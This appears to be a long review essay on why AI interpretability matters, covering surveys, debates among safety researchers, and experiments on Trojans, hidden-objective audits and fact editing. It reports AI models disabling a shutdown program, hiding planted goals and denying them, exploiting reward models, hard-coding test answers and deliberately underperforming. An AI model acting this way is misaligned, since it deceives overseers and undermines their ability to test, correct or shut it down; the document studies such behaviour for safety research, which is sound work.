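People who rate explanations as important may still choose a system that can't give them. In the votes on kidneys, 13 of the 36 jurors said it was at least fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, but only three chose a system that could give one. One group compared the patient to a lottery winner, who doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out.

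Jurors who wanted explanations mostly gave practical reasons. A rejected applicant could learn what to improve, an offender could learn what to work on, and people could notice and correct bias. Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation by appealing to similar benefits. But one juror appealed simply to a patient's right to know how the system reached its result. The contrast between medicine and the other scenarios may be partly due to the choice of witnesses. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses for the other scenarios were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters.

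A survey of dermatology patients seems to point the other way. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, an article about medical AI research, reports that explainability had a weight of 26.6% in these patients' preferences, compared with 20.6% for diagnostic accuracy. These weights come from conjoint analysis, in which people compare imaginary products with different combinations of features and researchers estimate how much each feature affects their choices. About 42% of the patients said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it made decisions.

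A feature's weight in such a survey depends on how much the feature varies across the imaginary systems. Suppose a patient values a full explanation as much as 10 percentage points of accuracy. If the systems are all between 90% and 95% accurate, accuracy can shift her judgment by at most 5 points and an explanation can shift it by 10, so explainability gets a weight of two-thirds. If they range from 70% to 95%, accuracy can shift it by 25 points, and the weight of explainability falls to 29%, even though her values haven't changed. The dermatology figures therefore can't establish that patients would accept a less accurate diagnosis in return for an explanation.

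Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried to control for accuracy by asking 150 Americans to compare three imaginary kinds of AI that were equally accurate on average. The first couldn't explain its decisions. The second explained its reasoning truthfully, but that reasoning could seem foreign. The third also explained its reasoning truthfully, and its designers had modelled that reasoning on how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem. Some 86.6% of participants could imagine at least one situation in which they would prefer the third, human-like AI, which is a low bar. Across 16 specific uses, a statistically clear majority chose it for five, including moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting.

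The descriptions were not neutral, because "thoughtful" and "informed" are more flattering than "foreign". It is still interesting that, for self-driving cars and kidney allocation, people ranked an understandable human-like AI that nobody could adjust above an understandable machine-like AI that they could adjust. If they cared about an AI's reasoning only because they wanted to correct it, one would expect the opposite order.

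### What a stated preference can show

These surveys are good evidence that many people want to know how AI systems reach decisions, especially decisions about crime, jobs and moral questions. They are weaker evidence that people care about a system's internal workings apart from its outputs.

Equally accurate systems can still make different mistakes. Someone might choose a kidney program that reasons like a doctor because she cares about its outputs and expects its mistakes to be milder or easier to spot.

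None of these researchers asked about two systems that would make the same decision in every possible case. They could have used the warehouse programs. Both receive only an applicant's postcode, but one uses it to look up the residents' race and the other to look up the travel time. If people still objected more to the first program after learning that the two would never disagree, they would seem to care about the mechanism itself. But some people might not believe this and might answer as if the programs could disagree.

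A survey also can't show that people are right to care. Some may want explanations because they think explainable systems are safer, which could be false. The juries' five days of evidence should have reduced factual mistakes like this. Others may think that institutions owe people their real reasons. That view needs an argument, because a majority can be wrong about what people owe each other.

The same caution applies when people don't want explanations. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that a blanket legal right to an explanation may go against citizens' preferences and best interests. The jurors' votes support the claim about preferences. But a right to explanation is partly meant to protect people whom the majority would leave without one, such as a patient who suspects the hospital has confused her with someone else.

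Preferences have some moral weight of their own. If Maria wants to know how the bank's program reached its decision, and telling her takes little effort, that is a reason to tell her, even if she can't use the information. People respect wishes about funerals for similar reasons. Interpretability would then have some value apart from making AI systems behave better, but only because somebody wants it, and perhaps not enough to outweigh a better diagnosis.

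### What language researchers use interpretability for

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, surveyed 138 people who work on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Although about 61% did not work on interpretability themselves, all but five people thought it was important. The most common reason, which 90% gave, was to understand what models can and can't do. Respondents also mentioned explanations for users (66%), making models more trustworthy (59%) and making them more capable (50%).

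Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. They may know its weaknesses better, or outsiders may have read only the best papers. Respondents thought interpretability was most useful for research on bias and reasoning. Nearly a third said it was not important for engineering large language models.

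The researchers then checked these impressions against citations. They started with every paper published at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, then added the papers that these cite or that cite them, for a total of 185,384. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield.

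Papers often cite work that had little influence on them, so Mosbach and colleagues also examined 456 papers from other subfields that the citation database had automatically labeled as strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than 33% of them proposed a new method, which is evidence against the complaint that interpretability research never leads to anything. But among the 50 most-cited papers from other subfields, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, so the field's most influential models and datasets would probably exist without interpretability research.

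For these figures, Mosbach and colleagues counted any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of a model's behaviour or inner workings. Some of the influential papers introduce datasets that measure whether a model favours stereotypes, which researchers can use without looking inside the model. The study therefore shows that people build on careful analysis of language models, but not how much of the benefit comes from studying internals.

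When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing from interpretability research, a quarter of the answers mentioned a unified picture of how models work. The next most common complaints were that the research wasn't useful in practice, didn't improve models and gave no guidance on what to do. Interpretability researchers have argued about these complaints for years. They mostly agree that the aim is to prevent harmful behaviour, but disagree about how to do it.

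### Whether interpretability can catch deception

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei expresses some of the highest hopes for the field. He wants a test like a brain scan that would reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power and where its safeguards are weak. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He argues that testing a model's behavior isn't enough, because a deceptive model would also hide its aims from testers. He describes a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI, and thinks it unacceptable for people to know so little about systems that will be very important.

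Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, disputed such hopes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He agrees that behaviour is poor evidence about a system that might be pretending. But he points out that current tools describe a network's activations only approximately and miss many features, so finding no sign of deception is weak evidence that there is none. He doesn't think black-box methods are reliable either, and recommends using several imperfect methods together.

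How much this helps depends on whether the methods fail in the same cases. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 30%. If their failures are unrelated, only $0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$ of deceptive models get past both. If the probe misses every model the test misses, 20% get past both, and the probe adds nothing. White-box methods have an advantage here, because a model that has learned to behave well in tests hasn't necessarily learned to disguise its activations. Nanda and Amodei can therefore agree that the research is worth doing, even though they disagree about how much people could safely rely on it.

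Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, was much more pessimistic in 2023. Nanda had listed twenty ways in which interpretability might reduce the dangers of AI, and Segerie argued against nearly all of them. One was to list every feature in a model and look for dangerous ones. Segerie thought this was hopeless, partly because features aren't dangerous on their own. For example, a model may use its knowledge of fertiliser to help a farmer and its knowledge of detonators to help a quarry.

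He preferred to prevent deception by building systems that have to reason in plain English, so that people can read their plans. He thought it about 60% likely that the first systems capable of dangerous plans would have to write out much of their reasoning. One critic, whom Segerie had quoted on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, replied that the alternatives were even harder. This is a serious objection, because a model can write out its reasoning without writing out its deception in a form that anyone can recognise.

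Segerie also argued that interpretability could do harm by giving people a false sense of control or by helping companies build more powerful systems. He gave the example of the logit lens, a technique for reading a model's provisional guess at each layer. Other researchers had used a very similar technique to make models run faster by stopping once the guess was good enough. He added that people who understood AI systems completely could still misuse them or race each other to build them, so some researchers would do more good by working on cooperation between companies and governments.

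He later wrote that some of his claims were wrong, and that sparse autoencoders and ways of steering models had made him more hopeful, but he stood by his view of the priorities. To answer him, one has to show that a researcher would do more good working on interpretability than on something else, not just that interpretability is useful.

### How to tell whether the research is working

Stephen Casper sees interpretability as a way to find and fix bugs. In a series of forum posts in 2023, he proposed judging interpretability tools by whether they do this at least as well as the alternatives. He complained that researchers often chose tiny networks and easy tasks, then judged an explanation by whether it sounded right. He trained two small networks to follow secret rules and invited people to work out the rules by studying the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges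 later that year.

Casper's test makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves, because a planted flaw or a secret rule gives them a definite answer to find. But a method that is good at finding flaws people know how to plant could still be bad at finding ones that arise in training. A method could also fail now and succeed after ten years of development, though Casper thinks there may not be that much time.

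In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had adopted a similar standard. Reverse-engineering whole networks was no longer its main goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations using few features. It later thought it had learned little from these scores, because nobody knew how much accuracy made an autoencoder useful.

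The team now recommends starting from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choosing what it calls a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models. Success at this task should make people more confident that they are making progress on the original problem. For example, researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can discover it. The team admits that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector could get a perfect score by catching models that openly plan to lie, yet miss models that lie without openly planning to.

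The team also advises trying the simplest method first. In one investigation, the researchers gave a Gemini model a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when asked to allow the shutdown. When the researchers read its chain of thought, the model seemed to be confused about whether to finish the problems or obey, though its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. They changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

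The researchers stopped there, without looking at the model's internals. That was sensible if the only aim was to learn whether a worrying behaviour had an innocent cause, because the new prompt tested their explanation directly. Someone curious about how a network weighs two conflicting instructions would have wanted them to continue. The team acknowledges that much of its work is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the traditional sense, and says the name doesn't matter.

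Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious goal the same month. He compared shallow methods to debugging a program with print statements, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. He thinks researchers could use a detailed account of a model's mechanism to tell apart two explanations that predict the same behaviour, as they might if the model is scheming. He also expects a deep understanding of present models to carry over better to future ones, which is close to the out-of-distribution argument. Gao wants much more understanding than Nanda's team thinks is practical, but largely because he expects it to reveal what models will do.

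### Research without a use in mind

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objects to requiring interpretability research to show in advance that it will be useful. He compared it to early research on electricity in a reply to Segerie's 2023 post. He thinks interpretability is the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this is enough to recommend it. But he agreed with Segerie that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

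Segerie replied that this argument proves too much, because people could use it to defend any research. Alchemists couldn't have listed the benefits of their methods for turning lead into gold either, and those methods had none. Answering him requires explaining why interpretability is more like the study of electricity than like alchemy. Ngo did point to discoveries he considered fundamental, including superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. Another commenter suggested that people who want a theory of deep learning should work on one directly and use interpretability to find where the theory fails.

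Ngo raised the same objection to Nanda's team in 2025. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might produce results within ten years. He complained that much of the AI safety field had stopped trying to solve the whole problem and was settling for small reductions in risk. People who disagreed replied that most progress comes from small steps, and that many steps together could greatly reduce the danger.

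The team disagrees with Ngo less than this exchange suggests. It accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, and thinks part of the field should pursue it. But it thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. It advises people who explore out of curiosity to set a time limit, often about two weeks, and then look for a task where their findings help.

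They disagree about how likely curiosity-driven projects are to succeed. Suppose a practical project reliably produces 5 units of benefit, while a curiosity-driven one has a 1% chance of producing 1,000 and otherwise produces nothing. The curiosity-driven project is worth $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$ units on average, twice as much. If its chance of success is 0.3%, it's worth only 3, less than the practical project. Nobody knows the real chance that precisely, and we can't estimate it from examples like Newton and Darwin, because we remember them for having succeeded.

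Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, makes a similar case for theory, using number theory as his example. The mathematician G. H. Hardy took pride in its uselessness in 1940, and in 1977 three computer scientists made it the basis of the RSA encryption system. This is a good answer to people who think that theory with no present use will never have one, but it is less reassuring to people who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years, because even after Hardy's remark the application took another 37 years. Potts also gives examples of interpretability research that has already improved models.

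One commenter worried that curiosity had helped create the danger, since people built powerful AI systems partly because they found the problem fascinating. Ngo answered that the early AI researchers had been trying to understand how thinking works, and that the field's rapid progress came after it set that question aside to pursue better scores. If he is right, AI became dangerous partly because researchers cared too little about understanding it, which is still an argument for understanding as a means to safety.

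### Understanding for its own sake

Some researchers think understanding needs no further purpose. Mosbach and colleagues ran a survey to measure the impact of interpretability, and many respondents objected to measuring it. "It's cool! That's enough for me," one wrote. Another said that without interpretability, "we're not doing science". Mosbach and colleagues sympathise with this view but don't report what share of respondents held it.

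Enjoying the research is a reason for someone to do it, and perhaps a weak reason for anyone else to pay for it. The remark about science is more ambitious, because it implies that a field building language models without knowing how they work is missing part of what a science is supposed to provide, even if the models work perfectly.

Nanda's team says it sympathises with people who care about scientific beauty, and adds that practical projects can be beautiful too. That is probably true, but the team treats beauty as something that makes researchers happier and more productive. Amodei comes closer to valuing understanding for reasons other than better AI behaviour when he mentions the possible rights of AI systems, though he devotes far more of his essay to preventing harm.

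Most of these arguments were among people who had come together because they feared AI disasters, so it isn't surprising that few of them defended understanding for its own sake. This is poor evidence that nobody should defend it.

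## Experiments on predicting and finding unseen behaviour

Anyone who values interpretability only as a warning of harmful outputs needs evidence that examining a network's internals reveals failures that ordinary tests miss. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can find the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. Part of the difficulty is that researchers cannot score a search for failures they don't know about. They have therefore worked mostly with networks whose odd behaviour they could check, because they had either planted it or held back the inputs that expose it.

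### Predicting which rule a network has learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on data that fitted more than one rule. They tried to predict from each model's internals which rule it would follow on new inputs.

The main task was to read a string of up to 40 brackets and answer true or false. A counting rule makes the answer true if the string has the same number of opening and closing brackets. A nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The string "(())" passes both rules and "(((" fails both. The string "())(" passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule, because its first three brackets include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

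Li and colleagues kept strings like "())(" out of the training data, so a network could answer every training example correctly with either rule. They then tested each network on 1,000 such strings to see which rule it followed.

They trained 270 networks with one to three layers, varying the random starting weights, the order of the data, the number of attention heads and the amount of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. (An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and passes on the weighted average.) Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but their answers differed widely on strings of the kinds missing from training. Some followed the counting rule and others came close to the nesting rule. Eighteen answered true whenever the first bracket was an opening one, and false otherwise.

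That last rule gives the wrong answer for about half of the familiar strings whose correct answer is "false", so the eighteen networks can't have been using it on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they were trained on. This is a small, unplanted example of the problem described in the out-of-distribution argument.

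Li and colleagues made their predictions by giving the networks familiar strings and looking at how each head weighted the brackets just before the network answered. Some heads separated the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far, such as the third bracket of "())(", from the rest. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position, and they expected networks with such a head to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head answered most of the missing strings according to the nesting rule. However, about a third of the networks that answered this way had no such head.

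They also tested several prediction methods on networks they had set aside. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Basis of the prediction | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
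| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The last row is a strong baseline that uses only a network's depth, number of heads and weight decay. It gave the best predictions when the results for other networks with those settings were already known. Internals gave better predictions only when the settings were new.

The middle row suggests that the predictions depended more on access to the model's internals than on understanding them. The method in that row applied a standard learning algorithm to 15 numbers, such as the largest weight that any head gave to a token. These numbers can be calculated without thinking about nesting, but they predicted behaviour about as well as the researchers' own insight did.

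In a second task, 79 networks turned English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second produces the correct question.

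Networks with a head that concentrated on the main clause's auxiliary were more likely to prefer the second rule. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head. About 76% of these preferred the second rule, and they made up 85% of all the networks that preferred it. These figures imply that 53 of the 79 networks preferred the second rule. Predicting that rule only for networks with such a head would have been right 57 times, a small improvement on the 53 from predicting it for every network.

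Unlike a safety tester, the researchers in both experiments also knew the candidate rules before they looked for matching heads, and could have discovered which rule a network followed just by giving it "())(". The results show that a network's internals can carry traces of how it will treat unfamiliar inputs, but not that someone who didn't know which inputs to worry about would recognise those traces. The predictions also come with no guarantee, unlike the compact proofs about networks that find the largest number.

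### A sign of a rule can work against the rule

Ablation means disabling part of a network to see what changes. Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket networks give equal weight to all earlier tokens, which removed any hierarchical pattern. If the hierarchical heads had been applying the nesting rule, the networks should have become worse at following it.

Some did, and their heads always gave more weight to the places where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. A more common kind of head, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching, favours those places only if the string also ends at one of them. The presence of sign-matching heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, but the heads were suppressing that rule. When the researchers flattened the attention of networks with these heads, the networks followed the rule more closely.

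This is less strange than it sounds. Fire engines outside a building are good evidence of a fire, even though their crews are putting it out. A network can also follow the nesting rule without any special pattern of attention. Score each opening bracket as 1 and each closing bracket as −1, and let the first layer average the scores up to each place. For "())(" the averages are

$$1,\quad 0,\quad -\tfrac{1}{3},\quad 0.$$

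A unit that computes $\max(0, -\text{average})$ turns these into 0, 0, 1/3 and 0. If the second layer averages those four numbers, it gets 1/12, and any result above zero means the string breaks the nesting rule. So a network could apply the rule this way while another of its heads interfered. A one-layer network can't take the second average, which may be why no one-layer network learned the rule.

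Li and colleagues think the sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Either way, networks that learn the nesting rule tend to have these heads, and that correlation is enough to make a prediction.

The reversal appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for their predictions, flattening the attention of either kind tended to make networks worse at nesting. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings behaved differently on unfamiliar ones. In the question task, disabling the relevant heads changed almost nothing.

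Still, these results suggest that a reliable sign is enough to predict a network's behaviour, even without a true account of its mechanism. But Li and colleagues could identify reliable signs because they had hundreds of similar networks and knew how each one behaved. The developer of a single large model has no such collection. If the next model is trained differently, the sign may stop working, and someone who doesn't know why it worked will struggle to predict this. The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 under new training settings is some evidence of this problem.

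Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, which found that internal features that helped cause a model's answers predicted its errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features that played no causal role.

In the ablations, flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Researchers often test explanations by disabling a component and running the usual tests. If they see no change, the component may still matter on inputs that the tests leave out.

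### Probes on unfamiliar data

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would help with unfamiliar inputs. If a feature represents a real concept, such as a request for help with a crime, a detector built on it should keep working when the wording changes. A plain probe might instead rely on accidental patterns in its training examples.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith and colleagues on Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests, some directly on a language model's activations and others on a small number of sparse autoencoder features. Both kinds did well on data like their training data. On data from other sources, the probes trained directly on activations remained nearly perfect, but the sparse autoencoder probes were clearly worse. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

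The comparison was fair, because a plain probe is the easy method that anyone would try first. The task was to recognise a kind of request that people really make, so it involved no planted flaw. The plain probe did better, and it requires access to activations but doesn't require anyone to understand them. One likely reason that probes on sparse autoencoder features did worse is that they lose whatever the autoencoder leaves out.

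We can't learn much from this about finding failures that nobody has thought of, because training a probe requires labelled examples of what it should detect. Researchers have plenty of harmful requests to use as examples, but no examples of unknown faults.

### Trojans in an image classifier

Stephen Casper, who compares deceptive models to models with Trojans, built a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools help people find planted Trojans. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve Trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

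Four of the triggers were small patches. Pasting a smiley face onto a photograph made the network classify it as a bullfrog about 96% of the time. Four were styles, such as redrawing the picture with the texture of jaguar fur. The other four were ordinary objects. For example, the network might classify a photograph containing a fork as a cicada. The researchers planted the Trojans by training the network further on data in which a small fraction of the pictures contained a trigger and had the wrong label. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

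They first tested 16 methods of making saliency maps on pictures that already contained a patch, which made the task easy. A good map should have highlighted the patch. They compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without using the network. Most of the methods struggled to beat it, and only one, occlusion, did so consistently. Occlusion is a black-box method, since it only covers parts of the picture and records how the output changes.

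A more basic limitation of saliency maps is that they need a picture containing the trigger. Someone who had such a picture could just notice that the network gets it wrong. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine methods of feature synthesis, including two new ones. These methods create or select pictures that make the network favour a chosen class. They use the network's weights to calculate which changes to a picture would make that class more likely. If smiley faces trigger "bullfrog", the results for "bullfrog" might look like smiley faces.

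The researchers showed each method's pictures to 100 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People picked correctly 49% of the time with the best single method, and no method worked for the style triggers. People who saw the pictures from all nine methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

So these methods give people information about inputs that they don't have. But the benchmark compared them only with guessing and with one another, not with a search that uses only outputs. The task was also easier than a real search, because the pictures were made for the class that each Trojan was meant to produce. Someone looking for an unknown flaw might have to examine all 1,000 classes. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted Trojans especially strongly, so ordinary bugs may be much harder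 to find.

The methods also helped people learn what set off the wrong answer without showing them much about the steps in between. Pictures designed to activate the output unit for "bullfrog" helped people more than pictures designed to activate internal units associated with it.

One of the new methods also found flaws that nobody had planted. It searched ordinary photographs for a small picture that would change a network's answer when pasted onto another photograph. Adding a cat could make the network classify an envelope as a carton, and adding young children could make it classify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. The researchers ran 5,000 searches, each on a pair of classes that the network tended to confuse. In 963 of them, the best picture worked on at least half of the photographs. This is better evidence of practical value than the results on planted Trojans, although confusable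 classes are the easiest case. When the researchers tried to make the network classify clothing as traffic lights or vehicles, only one of 1,000 pictures worked that often.

### Trojan hunting since 2023

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that the benchmark led to. One entry beat the 49% record. Entrants also had to find the triggers for four secret Trojans, and two entries identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The entries still failed to identify the style triggers.

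Both entries that found all four Trojans compared the network with a version without them. TextCAVs, for example, looked for concepts that affected the tampered network but not the clean one. This method is reasonable if someone suspects that an attacker has altered a public model, because the original may still be available. It is less useful against a flaw that arose in ordinary training, since there may be no version without the flaw.

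Language models have proved harder. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) analyses a 2023 competition in which entrants knew the outputs that the Trojans produced and had to find the text that triggered them. Entrants found it much easier to find some text that forced the output than to recover the text the organisers had planted, so the models evidently had many unintended triggers. An unintended trigger shows just as well that a model can produce a dangerous output, but someone who uses it to try to remove the planted flaw may repair the wrong thing.

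The largest effort has been TrojAI, a programme that the research agency of the US intelligence community announced in 2019. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways of detecting Trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a network's weights without running the network. It is fast, but works best on small networks when the examiner has others to compare them with. Trigger inversion works backwards from an output to an input that would cause it. It takes much more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the networks grew.

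An examiner can use either approach without understanding how the network works. Weight analysis can flag a network as suspicious even if nobody knows what the unusual weights do.

The programme's researchers also found what they call natural Trojans, shortcuts that networks learn in ordinary training and that an attacker could exploit in the same way. The husky classifier's reliance on snow would be an example. Reese and colleagues report that some of their methods can help find and fix such flaws. This partly answers the worry that tools tested on planted faults will miss real ones.

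They conclude that traditional methods of detecting Trojans in large language models are obsolete and computationally infeasible, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. They add that even after finding a Trojan, nobody can yet remove it and be sure that the model is clean.

### Auditing models with hidden aims

An auditing game is a search for an aim that researchers have planted in a model. The best-known example is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, even by exploiting the reward models' mistakes. Reward models are programs that grade a model's answers during training. The researchers also trained the language model not to admit that it sought high scores in this way.

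Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had its weights and training data, and all three worked out the aim. The fourth could only send the model text and read its replies, and it failed.

The successful teams had the model's training data as well as its weights, and the fourth team had neither, so the result doesn't establish that examining the network made the difference. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the data and tried to get the model to reveal its aim. A team can find a model's aim by reading its training data, without examining the network. Only one team had black-box access, so its failure could also have been bad luck.

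Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained three kinds of model to use secret information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an instruction written in code, and the third gave advice suited to the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret with help from one technique at a time.

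The most effective technique, prefilling, was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Prefilling uses only inputs and outputs, although many chat services don't let users do it. White-box methods also beat simple baselines, but by less. One of them, the logit lens, reads the model's provisional guesses, which in some cases included words related to women while the model was denying that it knew the user's gender.

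Training a model on a narrow topic can leave unusually clear traces in its activations, which could give white-box methods an unfair advantage. To avoid this, the researchers mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data for two of the three kinds of model. The white-box methods' successes still depended on reading a word or a labelled feature, not on knowing how the secret shaped the model's replies.

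### A benchmark of 56 models

A game with human teams is slow, and people can't replay it once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the teams with an AI agent that can repeat the exercise as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 models. Some models flattered users, some invented citations about AI safety, and some quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained all the models not to admit to their planted behaviours.

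The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
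| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of replying in a conversation. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts and returns the results in bulk. All three black-box tools were very useful with the helper but useless without it, partly because the agent used them badly on its own. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it.

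The white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones, and whether they beat plain chat depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The researchers had planted behaviours with either documents describing them or sample conversations showing them, then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. On models trained with the weaker method, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the behaviours had been planted with documents, but made little difference if they had been planted with conversations. On models trained with the stronger method, the tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

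An extra tool can send the agent after false leads. When the agent steered models towards honesty, they often falsely confessed to bad behaviour. Other tools found good evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, one model cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the answers it expected the tests to check. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

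In other cases, examining a model's internals gave the agent a useful hint. One model was biased against laws regulating AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which found features about regulation and criticism of government. The agent still had to confirm its suspicion by asking about particular laws. It also succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with prefilling and a helper, so knowing which concepts were active was useful but not necessary.

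No white-box tool helped the agent investigate a model that gave Anthropic employees only positive feedback. When the agent used a helper to make the model write the user's side of conversations, the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behaviour in nearly every run.

Plain chat is a fair baseline, but the comparison between the black-box and white-box tools was less fair. The helper could tailor its prompts to the agent's suspicions, while three of the white-box tools, including the sparse autoencoder, always read activations from the same 50 general prompts. A habit that appears only when a user mentions Anthropic might not show up in those activations. Text completion may also have succeeded partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. It worked best on models trained with documents, perhaps because a model that continues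 raw text can reproduce the contents of those documents.

Other features of the design should have helped the white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model to have one narrow habit changes a small, readable part of its internals, and that worrying behaviour in a real model might be more spread out. They also filtered the sparse autoencoder's output in several stages to make it easier for the agent to use. The result therefore can't be blamed entirely on unfair conditions, although a better white-box tool or a more capable agent could change the ranking.

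A model can hide an ability by not using it, and ordinary testing may not reveal this. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues of a game in which testers with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

The AuditBench models that were hardest to audit were those trained with sample conversations and the stronger method of preventing confessions. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in only 22.2% of its investigations of these models, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their training methods best represents how hard future models will be to audit.

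## Experiments on changing behaviour through internals

A developer who learns that her model flatters its users still has to correct the behaviour. She could reword the prompt, train the model on better examples, or alter its activations or weights directly. If understanding the mechanism helps people improve behaviour, direct changes should work better than prompting and training, which don't require looking inside the model, or at least work where those methods fail.

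### Finding a fact and changing it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where a language model stores facts such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle", and used the answer to decide which part of the model to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps people change it.

The method for finding facts, called causal tracing, compares three runs of the model. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second, researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers copy in the first run's activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. They then calculate how much of the lost probability comes back:

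$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If the probability rises to 0.462, for example, they have recovered half of it, so those activations probably carry much of the information about the city.

The editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer to a question. For example, it might make the model say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. A good edit also works when the question is reworded and doesn't change the model's answers about similar places.

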